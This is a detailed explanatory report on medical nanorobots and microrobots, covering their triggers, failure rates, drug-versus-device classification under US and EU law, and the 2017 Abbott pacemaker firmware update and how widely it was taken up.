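Urea, a waste product in urine, triggers the movement of the enzyme-driven particles that shrank bladder tumours in mice, but their payload has no trigger. *Urease-powered nanobots for radionuclide bladder cancer therapy* (Simó, Serra-Casablancas and colleagues, 2024) describes the particles as porous silica beads about 450 nanometres wide, coated with urease, an enzyme that breaks down urea into ammonia and carbon dioxide. The reaction is stronger on one side of the bead than on the other, so it creates an uneven concentration of ions that pushes the bead along.

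The push on a single bead is modest. The follow-up study *Nanomotor-Assisted Intravesical Chemotherapy for Bladder Tumor Reduction* (Fichna, Crespo-Cuadrado and colleagues, 2026) found that single beads spread out about 27% faster with urea at 300 millimolar, a concentration typical of human urine. Urea had more effect on a crowd of beads, which covered roughly two to three times as much area as without it. The beads probably help mainly by stirring the liquid, which keeps them from settling at the bottom of the bladder.

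Simó and colleagues put the beads directly into the bladders of mice with tumours, left them there for an hour and emptied the bladders before scanning. About 2.5% of the dose was in the tumour. The share was below 1% in each of three control groups, which received either beads without the enzyme or enzyme-coated beads in plain water. The treatment therefore depended on urea that the researchers supplied with the beads. Healthy bladders kept about 0.02% of the dose.

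The 90% shrinkage came from radioactive iodine the team attached to the beads. According to the review *Nanorobots and Exosomes*, the beads penetrated only about 0.1 millimetres. Radiation from this form of iodine can travel up to about two millimetres, which may explain why that depth was enough. Simó and colleagues' figures imply that the tumours were about three millimetres across, and the method might work less well on larger ones.

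A doctor could choose when to put the beads in, how much urea to add and when to empty the bladder. Emptying it removes most of the beads, and few other organs can be cleared this way. The iodine cannot be switched off, so it gives off radiation whether or not the bead has reached a tumour, and it takes eight days to lose half its strength.

Fichna and colleagues replaced the iodine with mitomycin C, a standard drug for bladder cancer, and a single dose reduced tumour volume in mice by 83%. Urea affected how these beads moved, but they released about 2% of the drug in 24 hours whatever the urea concentration.

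The reaction that drives the beads also produces ammonia, which is toxic. In dishes of mouse bladder cancer cells with 300 millimolar urea, every tested concentration of beads killed nearly all the cells within an hour. Ammonia builds up more easily in a small dish than in a bladder, which keeps filling with fresh urine, so the danger in a bladder is probably lower. Still, researchers should check carefully whether the beads harm healthy bladder tissue before trying them in people.

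The review *Micro/Nano-Motors for Enhanced Tumor Diagnosis and Therapy* also proposes urea-powered particles for the bloodstream. It gives urea concentrations of 275 to 409 millimolar in urine but only about 3 to 7 millimolar in blood. Even 300 millimolar urea speeds up the spread of single beads by only about a quarter, so the amount in blood seems unlikely to make much difference.

### Light-powered BrainBots

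Caltech's BrainBots respond to heat, which an operator produces by shining near-infrared light through the skull. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists create light-powered "BrainBots" that cross the blood-brain barrier*, describes each one as a hollow, tadpole-shaped silica shell containing ammonium bicarbonate as fuel and a medical dye that turns the light into heat. A plug of lauric acid, a fatty acid, keeps the fuel in. Just above 43°C, the plug melts and the fuel breaks down into gas, which escapes through the opening and pushes the shell forwards.

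In laboratory tests, the plug held for up to 48 hours at body temperature. Its melting point is six degrees above normal body temperature but only one or two above a very high fever, so the safety margin could be small in a very sick patient.

The propulsion is meant to help particles get through the cells that line the brain's blood vessels, which take in many particles but often return them to the blood instead of passing them on to the brain. In cell tests reported in *Photothermally gated nanorobots for active blood-brain barrier transcytosis and brain delivery*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that particles with both propulsion and aptamers crossed the barrier in much larger numbers than particles that had only aptamers or did not move.

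*Nanobots deliver cancer drugs to the brain* (Fox, 2026) reports results in mice with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The team measured a fivefold gain in delivery from the light eight hours after injecting BrainBots loaded with doxorubicin. This does not show what share of the dose arrived. If unlit particles delivered 0.1% of it, lit ones would have delivered only about 0.5%. Lit BrainBots slowed the cancer considerably but did not stop it. Over 12 days, tumours grew to 1.9 times their original size in mice given lit BrainBots, compared with 3.8 times in mice given doxorubicin alone and nearly seven times in untreated mice. The mice treated with BrainBots also lived longer and had less damage to the heart, lungs and liver.

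Heat might account for part of the extra delivery. Dolan mentions a separate 2026 mouse study in which researchers warmed the blood vessels of brain tumours with near-infrared light. This loosened the barrier and let through more than four times as much of a platinum-based drug. Yoo, Kim and colleagues found that the barrier stayed intact in their animals, which is evidence against this explanation. Warming the brain to the same temperature and injecting particles that have aptamers but no fuel would test it further.

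The operator cannot use the light to control the release of the drug. The silica shell releases doxorubicin as it breaks down, which happens faster in an acidic tumour but also happens elsewhere, so BrainBots that never reach the brain still release their drug. Reaching BrainBots with light would also be harder in people, whose skulls are much thicker than those of mice and whose tumours may lie several centimetres deep. Fox reports that the team is working on better ways to deliver the light.

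### Microrobots with computers on board

None of these agents contains electronics. In December 2025, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan reported in *Science Robotics* that they had built microrobots with electronics on board. Each is roughly 0.2 by 0.3 millimetres, about a thousand times as wide as a BrainBot, and has a processor, a small memory, a temperature sensor and solar cells. Researchers program the robots with flashes of light. The robots have addresses, so robots under the same lamp can receive different programs.

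A robot moves by creating an electric field in the surrounding liquid. The field pushes dissolved ions, which drag water along with them. In laboratory dishes, the robots measured temperature to within about a third of a degree and changed their movement in response. They could also encode a reading in a pattern of small movements, which the researchers decoded through a microscope.

These robots can receive new instructions after release, which no DNA barrel or BrainBot can. But they are a long way from working inside a patient. They get both their power and their programs from light, most of which tissue blocks within a short distance. Their propulsion would probably also be weaker in the body, because salty fluids conduct electricity well, so a given current produces a smaller electric field. The robots are too wide for the smallest blood vessels, their silicon circuits would not dissolve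 quickly enough to be useful, and they do not carry a drug.

### How built-in triggers fail

An agent may open in the wrong place because healthy tissue can produce the same signal as diseased tissue. Datta and colleagues describe enzyme triggers for tumours, inflamed tissue and chronic wounds. If the same enzyme is active in tumours and wounds, a cancer patient recovering from surgery may have the trigger in the surgical wound as well as in the tumour.

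Requiring two signals reduces this risk. Suppose the two locks open independently. If healthy cells open each lock 1% of the time, they will open both only 0.01% of the time. However, the second lock also means that more tumour cells are missed. If tumour cells open each lock 90% of the time, they will open both only 81% of the time. The protection is weaker if the two molecules tend to occur on the same healthy cells.

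The opposite failure is an agent that never opens. The lymphoma cells that opened none of the DNA barrels were a useful control in the laboratory, but a patient whose tumour lacked the right molecules would go untreated. To the doctor, this would look like a drug that does not work. The obvious response would be to raise the dose, which would put more unopened agents into the patient.

Some agents leak without any trigger. When Douglas and colleagues assembled their barrels, only 48% were closed at first. Adding two temporary strands to hold the halves together raised this to 97.5%, which still left about one barrel in 40 open from the start. Simó and colleagues found that after an hour in urine from mice with tumours, only about 60% of the radioactive label used for scanning was still intact on their beads, compared with more than 90% in pure water. They measured the gold on the beads separately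 to confirm that the scans had tracked the beads themselves. If the iodine used for treatment came off as easily, part of the radiation dose would travel with the urine instead of staying on the beads.

The strength of the signal also differs between patients. Urea in urine varies by about half within the normal range, and a doctor can compensate by adding urea, as Simó and colleagues did. A doctor cannot so easily compensate for a tumour that is less acidic than usual or has few of the right molecules on its surface. The doctor could test a tissue sample and choose between ready-made versions of the agent, but the sample may not represent the whole tumour, and the signal may change after the test.

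### A small error rate in a very large dose

Suppose a dose contains N agents, each carrying an amount m of the drug, and each has a probability p of opening away from its target. The expected stray dose is then

stray dose = N · p · m

A particle about the size of a BrainBot could plausibly carry one femtogram (10⁻¹⁵ grams) of drug, so a 10-milligram dose would require 10¹³ particles.

| Probability of opening off target | Particles that open off target | Stray dose |
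|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 billion | 0.1 milligrams |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 1 microgram |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 10 nanograms |

Even if only one particle in a million opens in the wrong place, that is ten million particles. For most chemotherapy drugs, 10 nanograms would do no noticeable harm. Thrombin is more worrying, because it activates other proteins that produce more thrombin, so a small amount concentrated in one vessel could have a large effect.

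An error rate of one in 100 matters a great deal if few particles reach the target. If 1% of the particles reach the tumour and open there, they deliver 0.1 milligrams, the same as the stray dose. Healthy tissue would still be exposed to far less of the drug than after an ordinary injection of the same 10 milligrams, most of which would end up outside the tumour.

Dividing the dose among many particles also spreads the risk across patients. If the whole dose is in one capsule with a 1% chance of opening in the wrong place, on average one patient in 100 receives all of the drug in the wrong place and the other 99 receive none there. If the dose is split among 10¹³ particles that each have the same 1% chance and fail independently, every patient receives almost exactly 1% of the dose in the wrong place. That is usually preferable, but the particles may not fail independently, because a bad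 batch or unusual body chemistry could raise the error rate of all the particles in a patient at once.

Very low error rates are also hard to prove. Douglas and colleagues counted open and closed barrels by hand in electron microscope images. If someone counted 1,000 barrels and found none open, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30 billion open particles in the dose above. Makers would need a method that measures the drug leaked from billions of particles together, preferably in blood and at body temperature.

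### What "autonomous" means here

Douglas and colleagues call their barrel autonomous, and Fichna and colleagues use the same word for the motion of urea-powered beads. The word is fair if it means that the agent responds without an operator. A BrainBot is less autonomous in this sense, since someone has to switch on the light. Wei Gao, who leads the Caltech laboratory, told Dolan that BrainBots have "no electronic processors or autonomous decision-making capabilities".

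Douglas and colleagues compare closing their barrel to setting a mousetrap, and the comparison also fits how the barrel opens. Once set, a mousetrap needs no operator, but it closes on a finger as readily as on a mouse. Similarly, the barrel opens for any cell with the right two molecules, cancerous or not. It has no representation of a tumour or of the patient's health, and no goals to choose between.

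The Pennsylvania and Michigan robots are more flexible, because their programs can make an action depend on a measurement. A researcher still writes the rule for what the robot should do at each temperature. People make the equivalent choices for DNA locks and fatty-acid plugs in the laboratory.

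## Deciding whether a nanorobot is a drug or a device

Before a company can test a nanorobot in people, it has to find out whether the law treats the nanorobot as a drug or a device. Drugs and devices go to different reviewers, who expect different evidence, and the classification also affects which recall powers a regulator has later. A nanorobot that moves under outside control, releases a medicine and then dissolves has features of both.

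### The American test

The FDA's *Classification of Products as Drugs and Devices and Additional Product Classification Issues* (2017) explains how the agency distinguishes drugs from devices. The legal definition of a drug is broad enough to cover every medical product the agency regulates. The narrower definition of a device covers instruments, implants and similar articles that do not achieve their primary intended purposes through chemical action in or on the body, and do not depend on being metabolised to achieve them.

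The FDA defines chemical action as a product interacting at the molecular level either with the body, to bring about a bodily response, or with a foreign substance or organism, to change how it affects the body. Attraction between molecules is enough, even if no chemical bond forms or breaks. Passing heat or electromagnetic energy to the body does not count. In one of the agency's examples, which comes close to a nanorobot, gold nanoparticles in a tumour absorb electromagnetic energy and turn it into heat. The heat kills the cancer cells, so this is not chemical action.

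A product's side effects and how the body disposes of it do not affect whether it is a drug or a device. An absorbable suture can be a device even though the body breaks it down chemically, because its purpose is to hold tissue together. Likewise, a microrobot does not become a drug just because it is biodegradable. The clause about metabolism is less settled, since the FDA offers no guidance on it and notes that it has seldom been at issue.

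Most of the agents described so far carry a drug, so many of them would probably be combination products. Under the FDA's *Product Jurisdiction* (21 CFR Part 3, 2021), a combination product's primary mode of action determines which reviewers take the lead. The primary mode of action is the one the agency expects to contribute most to the product's overall therapeutic effect. Drug reviewers lead if it is a drug's action, device reviewers if it is a device's, and biologics reviewers if it is a biological product's, a category that includes most proteins.

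When nobody can tell which action contributes most, the product goes to the part of the FDA that regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness, under the current wording of the eCFR's *Designated agency component*. If there are no such products, it goes to the part with the most expertise in the most significant of those questions. A company can request a formal decision in up to 15 pages, including its own recommendation. If the FDA does not reply within 60 days, the recommendation stands.

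Industry lawyers quoted in Citeline's *FDA Final Guidance On Drug/Device Classifications Misses The Mark, Attorneys Say* complained that the 2017 guidance left the FDA too much freedom to keep choosing the drug route, which is usually more demanding. In 2021, a federal appeals court limited that freedom by ruling that the FDA could not regulate a product as a drug if it met the definition of a device. The case concerned a barium liquid that makes the gut visible on X-rays. Congress responded in 2022 by declaring contrast agents and most radioactive drugs to be drugs, but it did not change the general rule.

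### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, usually called the MDR, has a similar test. A device must not achieve its principal intended action by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, though such means may assist it. For products that join a drug and a device, the outcome depends on what each part does:

- If the drug only assists the device, the MDR applies, and Rule 14 puts the product in Class III. A stent with a drug coating is a typical example.
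- If the drug's action is the principal one, medicines law covers the whole product.
- If the device exists to deliver the drug, and the two form a single-use product intended only for that combination, medicines law applies again. A prefilled syringe is a typical example.

When medicines law covers such a product, Article 117 of the MDR still requires the company to show that the device part meets the safety requirements for devices. The company may need an opinion from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices in the EU.

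Rule 22 puts an active therapeutic device in Class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment, as closed-loop systems do. Rule 19 puts devices containing nanomaterial in Class III if their potential for internal exposure is medium or high.

A nanomaterial's particles must be loose or clumped together, and at least half of them must measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one external dimension. BrainBots and the urea-powered bladder beads are too large to qualify, but the ETH Zurich capsule might, even though it is far larger, because it contains iron oxide nanoparticles. Those particles are set in gelatin, so they are hardly loose or clumped, but the capsule releases them when it dissolves.

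### A capsule carrying a clot-dissolving drug

The ETH capsule is fairly easy to classify under US law when it carries tPA. The gelatin and metal capsule delivers the tPA, which treats the clot chemically by activating a blood protein that cuts the fibres holding the clot together. Because tPA is a protein, its action is that of a biological product. The FDA moved clot-dissolving proteins to its drug centre in 2003, so that centre would presumably lead the review, with advice from the device centre.

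The regulation requires comparing what each part of the product contributes to the therapeutic effect, and steering only determines where that effect happens. A company could reasonably argue that the new product's medical value comes from the steering, since tPA is an old drug, but medical value is not the basis for the comparison.

The answer would be less clear for a robot that broke up a clot by tumbling and also released a drug. Suppose that tumbling alone cleared 30% of the clot in an hour, the drug alone cleared 30%, and the two together cleared 90%. Neither contributes obviously more, so the FDA would need its fallback rule. If the most serious concerns were loose fragments and damage to the vessel wall, the device centre would have a good claim to review it.

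Ceylan and colleagues' prediction that most first-generation microrobots will go through Class III therefore seems right for agents that act mechanically but doubtful for drug carriers. A capsule that worked mainly through tPA would probably need a licence as a biological product instead.

In the EU, a single-use capsule sold already loaded with tPA would probably come under medicines law. The same capsule sold empty for hospitals to fill would be a device, almost certainly in Class III, where the MDR puts devices intended specifically for direct contact with the brain's arteries.

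### DNA devices

Everything the DNA barrel does to a cell, from opening to delivering its payload, depends on binding, even though its hinges and locks make it look more like a machine than most drugs do. The FDA lists polymyxin B, an antibiotic that works by binding to bacterial membranes through intermolecular forces, as an example of chemical action. A company therefore could not avoid drug classification by showing that the barrel only binds to its target without reacting with it. European regulators would probably call the same binding pharmacological or immunological.

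The DNA sheet that carries thrombin would be a drug or, because thrombin is a protein, a biological product, though its classification is slightly more debatable. The sheet is meant to block a tumour's blood supply, and the FDA regulates plastic beads that do this as devices. But the beads plug the vessel themselves, whereas thrombin makes the patient's blood clot by causing a response at the molecular level, which the FDA defines as chemical action.

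How the FDA would classify the DNA container itself is less clear. The agency might call it a device part, which would make the nanorobot a combination product, or treat it as an ingredient of the medicine, as it does with liposomes, the fatty bubbles that carry some chemotherapy drugs. The second seems more likely, since the container also works by binding.

### Particles that run on urea

How the bladder beads are classified depends heavily on what they carry. With mitomycin C attached, they kill cancer cells chemically, so both the US and the EU would probably treat them as a drug.

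When nanorobots carry radioactive iodine, the radiation kills the tumour cells. The FDA already regulates radioactive glass beads for liver tumours as devices. The 2022 law counts radioactive drugs as drugs, with an exception for implants and similar articles. It is hard to say whether nanorobots are similar to an implant if most of them leave the bladder after an hour.

The urease on the beads also causes a chemical reaction in the patient, but this alone should not make the beads a drug. The reaction moves the beads, which is neither a bodily response nor the main purpose of the treatment, and the ammonia it produces is a by-product. The FDA reasons in much the same way about a hip implant, which provokes a chemical response in nearby tissue but remains a device because its purpose is to restore the patient's movement.

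This reasoning might not hold if the manufacturer claimed that the ammonia helps to kill the tumour. According to the FDA, two products with the same composition can fall into different categories if their purposes differ. A vaginal lubricant is a device if it only reduces friction, but can be a drug if the manufacturer sells it to prevent infection by chemical action.

### What counts as "active" and "implantable"

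The EU puts every active implantable device, such as a pacemaker, in Class III, along with any active device that controls it. The definitions of "active" and "implantable" suit pacemakers well but are awkward for small agents.

Under the MDR, a device is active if it depends on a source of energy other than gravity or energy "generated by the human body for that purpose", and acts by converting that energy or changing its density. The magnetic capsule is active because it turns energy from the coils into motion. A BrainBot is also active because it needs light from outside and carries its own fuel.

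A bead that runs on the patient's own urea is harder to classify. The most natural reading is probably that a device powered by the body is not active, which would exclude the bead. But the words "for that purpose" suggest that the bead is active, because the body makes urea to get rid of nitrogen, not to power beads. A hand-operated syringe fits the exclusion much better, since somebody pushes the plunger to make it work. Simó and colleagues supplied the urea themselves, so the energy in their experiment did not come from the animal's body. On the first reading, then, the same bead could be active or not depending on who supplied the urea, which seems a poor guide to its risk.

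A device is implantable if a clinician puts it completely inside the body and it is meant to remain in place after the procedure. The definition includes devices that the body partly or wholly absorbs. Only devices placed partly inside the body must stay there for at least 30 days. Read literally, the definition covers an agent that dissolves six hours after the procedure but not one that dissolves five minutes before it ends. It is also unclear whether a particle drifting through the bloodstream "remains in place".

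The bladder beads are also hard to fit to the definition. Most of them leave when the doctor empties the bladder, but those that reach the tumour are supposed to stay there, and the definition does not specify what share of a product has to remain.

A device that dissolves quickly may not be in a lower class. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (2021) counts the time a product stays in or on the body, not the time it takes to apply. It also treats entry through a needle as surgically invasive. An injected device that the body mostly absorbs is therefore in Class IIb if it is meant to last less than an hour, and in Class III if it is meant to last longer. If it is intended specifically for the brain's arteries, it is in Class III however briefly it lasts.

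The "implantable" label matters more for what happens afterwards. As the Medical Device Coordination Group notes, patients with an implant must receive a card and information about the device, and hospitals must record the identifier of every Class III implant. Manufacturers must keep technical documents for implants for at least 15 years, compared with 10 for other devices. A patient whose capsule dissolved during the procedure might not get the card, even if its nanoparticles stayed in the liver for months.

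### Similar particles, different answers

Regulators have already classified injected particles that resemble some of these agents. In 2009, the FDA approved ferumoxytol, an intravenous injection of coated iron oxide nanoparticles, as a drug for people with kidney disease who lack iron. The body breaks the particles down and uses the iron to make red blood cells. Because the treatment depends on being metabolised, it cannot be a device.

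NanoTherm, from the German company MagForce, also consists of coated iron oxide nanoparticles. Doctors inject it into a brain tumour and apply an alternating magnetic field, which heats the particles and the surrounding tissue. MagForce obtained European certification for it as a device in 2010, and the FDA later allowed a trial in prostate cancer under its rules for experimental devices.

These decisions are consistent because the materials are similar but the purposes differ. They suggest that a magnetic swarm designed only to heat a tumour could reasonably be classed as a device. That classification would be much harder to justify if the swarm also released doxorubicin.

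Hafnium oxide particles are harder to classify. The French company Nanobiotix makes a version called NBTXR3, which doctors inject into a tumour before radiotherapy. Hafnium absorbs X-rays much better than tissue does and releases electrons that increase the damage to nearby cancer cells. In 2019 the company obtained European certification for the particles as a Class III device, but the US FDA handled them as a drug.

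In this case the particle and its mechanism were the same in both places. The European decision of 2019 seems to fit the FDA's own gold example better, since hafnium oxide also works by passing on energy. The electrons damage DNA chemically, by splitting water molecules into reactive fragments, but this need not make the particle a drug, since ordinary radiotherapy does the same and radiotherapy machines are devices.

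A developer therefore cannot assume that a decision in Europe will hold in the US, or the reverse. Even within the US, a decision covers only the product and use that the company described. The FDA can also change the decision for public health reasons without the company's consent, if scientific evidence supports the change.

### Does it help if the ingredients are already in approved products?

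Regulators approve a product for a specific use, so the medical history of its ingredients does not mean it is close to approval. Capsules like ETH Zurich's contain gelatin, iron oxide, tantalum and tPA, which are all already used in medicine, but nobody has approval to release tPA from a magnetic capsule in a brain artery.

Parts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. In the mouse stroke experiment, the labelled blood cells and the magnet did detectable harm only when used together. Nauber, Goudu and colleagues (2023), in *Medical microrobots in reproductive medicine from the bench to the clinic*, warn that developers of a combined product cannot directly use what is already known about each part's toxicity and spread through the body. They expect a full assessment of risks and benefits. They add that common sterilisation methods, such as heat, radiation and ethylene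 oxide, may damage soft microrobots, so even a safe material may need a new manufacturing process.

Still, known ingredients should shorten the safety work. The capsule has a volume of about 2.5 cubic millimetres. Even if it were solid iron oxide, it would contain only about 10 milligrams of iron, roughly a fiftieth of the 510 milligrams in one standard dose of ferumoxytol. Years of research into whether the body can cope with that much iron therefore seem unnecessary. Researchers could instead study whether the nanoparticles could clump together in a small brain vessel. The comparison with ferumoxytol does not settle that question, because ferumoxytol spreads through the whole bloodstream.

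The drug partly determines how much existing evidence a company can reuse in its application. For a conventional drug, such as many antibiotics, US law lets a company rely on some of the FDA's earlier findings about an approved product. That route is not available for biological products such as tPA. The clot-dissolving version of the capsule might therefore need more new evidence than an antibiotic version, although both would have the same shell.

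Biocompatibility is harder to achieve for agents that contain nickel or neodymium, because these metals are toxic. A coating would not solve this, because the international standard that Nauber and colleagues cite requires the entire device to be biocompatible, not only its surface.

### Whether nanorobots need a category of their own

Some researchers think the existing law is inadequate. *Nanorobotic Approaches Against Multidrug-Resistant Infections* (Sayad, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of regulatory and ethical frameworks among the main obstacles to human use. A stronger view is that neither "drug" nor "device" fits "active nanomedical devices", which move or respond inside the body.

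Nauber and colleagues expect the existing regulatory categories to work for microrobots. They think most authorities would treat the non-biological part of a microrobot as a medical device, and that adding a drug or a living cell would make it a combined product, which is more complex to approve. They advise developers to consult regulators as early as possible.

The existing categories do seem sufficient for the narrow question of who reviews what. US law has a fallback for products that nobody can place. In the EU, agents driven by living bacteria cannot be devices, because the MDR excludes products that rely on living organisms for their intended purpose, but medicines law would presumably cover them.

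The critics have a better case about evidence. Sayad and colleagues apply the standard questions of drug testing to nanorobots, asking how the drug gets out of the carrier and how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the product. These questions are sensible, but they don't cover what happens if the coils lose power as a capsule approaches a junction. Device engineers would ask about the coils, but may have little experience with a dose of 10¹³ particles. A new legal category would not fill either gap by itself, but agreed test methods probably would, and regulators could adopt them without changing the law.

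### Navigation software that learns

The magnets and software that steer an agent are a device even if the agent is legally a medicine. Under the MDR, software that drives a device is in the same class as that device. If the magnets steer an active implantable device, they belong in Class III, and so does their software.

If the capsule comes under medicines law, however, it is arguably not an active implantable device. The magnets might then be only in Class IIb, under the rules for devices that apply energy or administer medicines in a potentially hazardous way. The wording therefore seems to allow a perverse result, in which adding tPA to a capsule leads to a lighter review of the magnets that steer it.

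Rule 22 might not close the gap, because a manufacturer could argue that a system that tracks a capsule and corrects its course has no diagnostic function. Such a system is closed-loop in the engineering sense, but it measures the capsule's position, not the patient's condition. The argument would be weaker if the software also measured blood flow and used it to choose the treatment.

Software that uses machine learning also comes under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Ebers (2024) explains in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation* that the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment, which generally means Class IIa or above. Navigation software would therefore be high-risk whether it was in Class IIb or Class III. Its maker would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy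 and cybersecurity, and the notified body would check these along with the requirements for devices.

A neural network that learned to find a capsule on X-ray images would almost certainly count as AI in this sense. A navigation program that uses fixed formulas to turn a desired force into coil currents probably would not, although Ebers finds the boundary unclear.

Human oversight would be difficult in an artery with fast blood flow, where the capsule moves too quickly for anyone to react. A person could still approve the route beforehand and limit what the software may do.

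Ebers also reports that notified bodies do not certify software that keeps learning in use. They require the manufacturer to freeze the software before they assess it. A navigation program could therefore learn from past patients during development but could not adapt during a procedure, and a significant later change would need a new assessment.

These rules may change before any microrobot reaches the European market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published that December, would revise the MDR and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, the proposal aims to create a single framework for medical devices that use AI and to apply the AI Act to them only in a limited way. Several governments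 support this, though some want more detail on the AI requirements that would replace the Act's.

The proposal would also help national authorities coordinate their decisions on whether a product is a device and which class it belongs to. It would create a route adapted to "breakthrough" devices as well. Both changes could help makers of microrobots. As of June, the Council of the European Union had not agreed on its position, and the European Parliament aimed to vote on its own position in early 2027.

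## Changing the software of a device in the body

A pacemaker can stay in a patient's chest for about ten years, and its manufacturer may discover a fault in the firmware long after regulators approved it. New software can often correct the fault without surgery, and it can sometimes make up for faulty hardware too. Walter reports in *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* that in March 2026 the company released software that stops some of its pacemakers from dropping into a basic safety mode because of a battery problem.

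*Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* counted 523 US medical device recalls between 2002 and 2010 that listed software as the reason. Of these, 428 mentioned a software upgrade, but only 13 mentioned one that would be available online. In most of the highest-risk recalls, company representatives either visited to install the upgrade or had the device shipped back. Patients can't ship back an implanted pacemaker, so they usually have to go to a clinic for new firmware.

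### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters, which was betting that shares in St. Jude Medical would fall, published a report on security flaws in the company's heart devices. The report drew on research by the security firm MedSec (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017 and within days released a patch for Merlin@home, the bedside transmitter that sends data from the implant to the doctor. It did not release new firmware for the pacemakers until August 2017, a year after the flaws became public.

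The main flaw was in how the pacemaker verified the source of commands. According to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a highly skilled attacker close to the patient could have changed the settings or run down the battery. Neither Abbott nor the FDA knew of anyone who had been harmed this way. The new firmware required authorisation from any device that tried to communicate with the pacemaker.

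The FDA approved the firmware and treated its release as a recall of 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States, although Abbott did not ask for any of them back. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* gives a worldwide total of about 750,000.

Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017) told doctors how to install new firmware on a pacemaker. The doctor first prints the patient's settings in case the pacemaker loses them, then holds a wand over the chest while the programming device sends the firmware. The update takes about three minutes, during which the pacemaker runs in a backup mode that paces the heart at 67 beats per minute, whatever the patient's own settings. Afterwards the pacemaker should go back to those settings, and the doctor checks that it has.

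Abbott also published the failure rates it expected, based on earlier firmware updates. The last column of the table shows how many patients each rate would affect if all 465,000 had the update.

| Malfunction | Expected rate | Expected patients |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

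A patient whose pacemaker reloads its old firmware after a failed update is no worse off than before, and a doctor with a printout can re-enter lost settings. Complete loss of function is more dangerous because it could kill a patient whose heart barely beats without the pacemaker. For these patients, Abbott suggested doing the update somewhere with temporary pacing equipment and a replacement pacemaker at hand.

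Abbott and the FDA both advised against replacing the pacemakers as a precaution. A large US registry study published in 2010 found major complications in about 4% of patients within six months of a routine replacement of a pacemaker or defibrillator. At that rate, replacing all 465,000 pacemakers would have caused major complications in more than 18,000 people. New firmware was clearly the better way to fix the flaw, though it was less clear that every patient needed the fix.

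### Doctors who advised against it

Several heart specialists thought the update was riskier than the flaw. Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2017, reported that the cardiology department at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell and Hartford Hospital in Connecticut were not recommending the update. John Mandrola, a specialist in Louisville, discussed it only with patients who asked. Rhea Pimentel says in The University of Kansas Health System's *Heart Hacking* that her team does not encourage patients to have the update either.

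Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital put a patient's chance of being hacked at one in a billion. If that is right, the doctors who advised against updating had a strong case. Across 465,000 patients, the expected number of hacked pacemakers would be about 0.0005, while the expected number that stop working because of the update would be 14. The two risks would be equal only if a patient's chance of a disabling attack were about one in 33,000.

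But nobody had a good way to estimate the chance of an attack. Past data can show how often a firmware update fails, but an attack depends on whether somebody decides to try it, and one person with a working method could repeat it on many patients. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA told the Journal that the flaws posed an "unacceptable" risk, and cautioned doctors against dismissing the risk of hacking as negligible. An attack could also be more dangerous than a failed update, because a doctor is with the patient during an update, possibly with temporary pacing ready, while an attack could happen when no medical help is nearby.

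By October 2017 the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during the update, none of which mentioned serious harm. The agency could ensure a fix was available but could not make patients accept it.

### How many patients had the update

Only 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, and there were no pacing failures, according to a 2018 study by Saxon and colleagues cited in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019). The lack of failures offers some reassurance about common problems but is weaker evidence about rare ones. At the rate Abbott predicted, a study would need to include about 100,000 updates to have a 95% chance of recording at least one complete loss of function.

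In April 2018 Abbott released a similar update for its defibrillators. The update also added an alert for a battery fault that could suddenly drain the device. The FDA recommended this update for all eligible patients (American Hospital Association, 2018), whereas for the pacemaker update it had only advised doctors and patients to discuss the risks and benefits. The FDA may have given firmer advice because the battery fault was a known danger rather than a hypothetical one.

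The best figures on outcomes come from Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019), which covers more than 406,000 updates to pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide over two years. Complications followed about 130 of them (0.032%). In about 80 cases the patient felt discomfort from the backup pacing, and in about 28 the patient had minor harm such as dizziness. About 16 patients needed more surgery, and roughly one had major harm such as fainting.

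Based on these numbers, the update seems to have been about as safe as Abbott had predicted, and perhaps safer. But the numbers come from Abbott itself and depend on doctors reporting what went wrong. Doctors may also have avoided updating the pacemakers of patients who relied on them most, which would make the update look safer than it would have been if every patient had received it.

A few defibrillators could not complete the update because of an existing hardware fault. They stayed in backup mode, and surgeons removed some of them. Abbott's remedy was new software for the clinic's programmer that would detect the fault and block the update. The programmer already blocked the update if the patient's heart was beating dangerously fast, because a defibrillator cannot deliver a shock during the three-minute update.

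After two years, only about a quarter of Abbott's active devices had the new firmware, although Abbott and the FDA were by then recommending it for all eligible patients. An update that needs a clinic visit, a willing doctor and a willing patient will probably spread slowly unless the danger is obvious.

### A defibrillator that was only half updated

The bedside transmitters were much easier to update than the implants' firmware, because Abbott could send them new software over the network. Nearly all the transmitters in active use received their update, compared with 24% of the eligible implants, according to Elsevier's *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022).

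The release describes a case report by Qian, Channels and colleagues about a woman in this position. She came to an emergency department after her defibrillator had shocked her twice without warning. Her doctors think it happened like this:

1. Her updated transmitter connected to the defibrillator and disconnected again several times in a short period.
2. The old firmware in the defibrillator took this for a possible attack and switched to backup mode.
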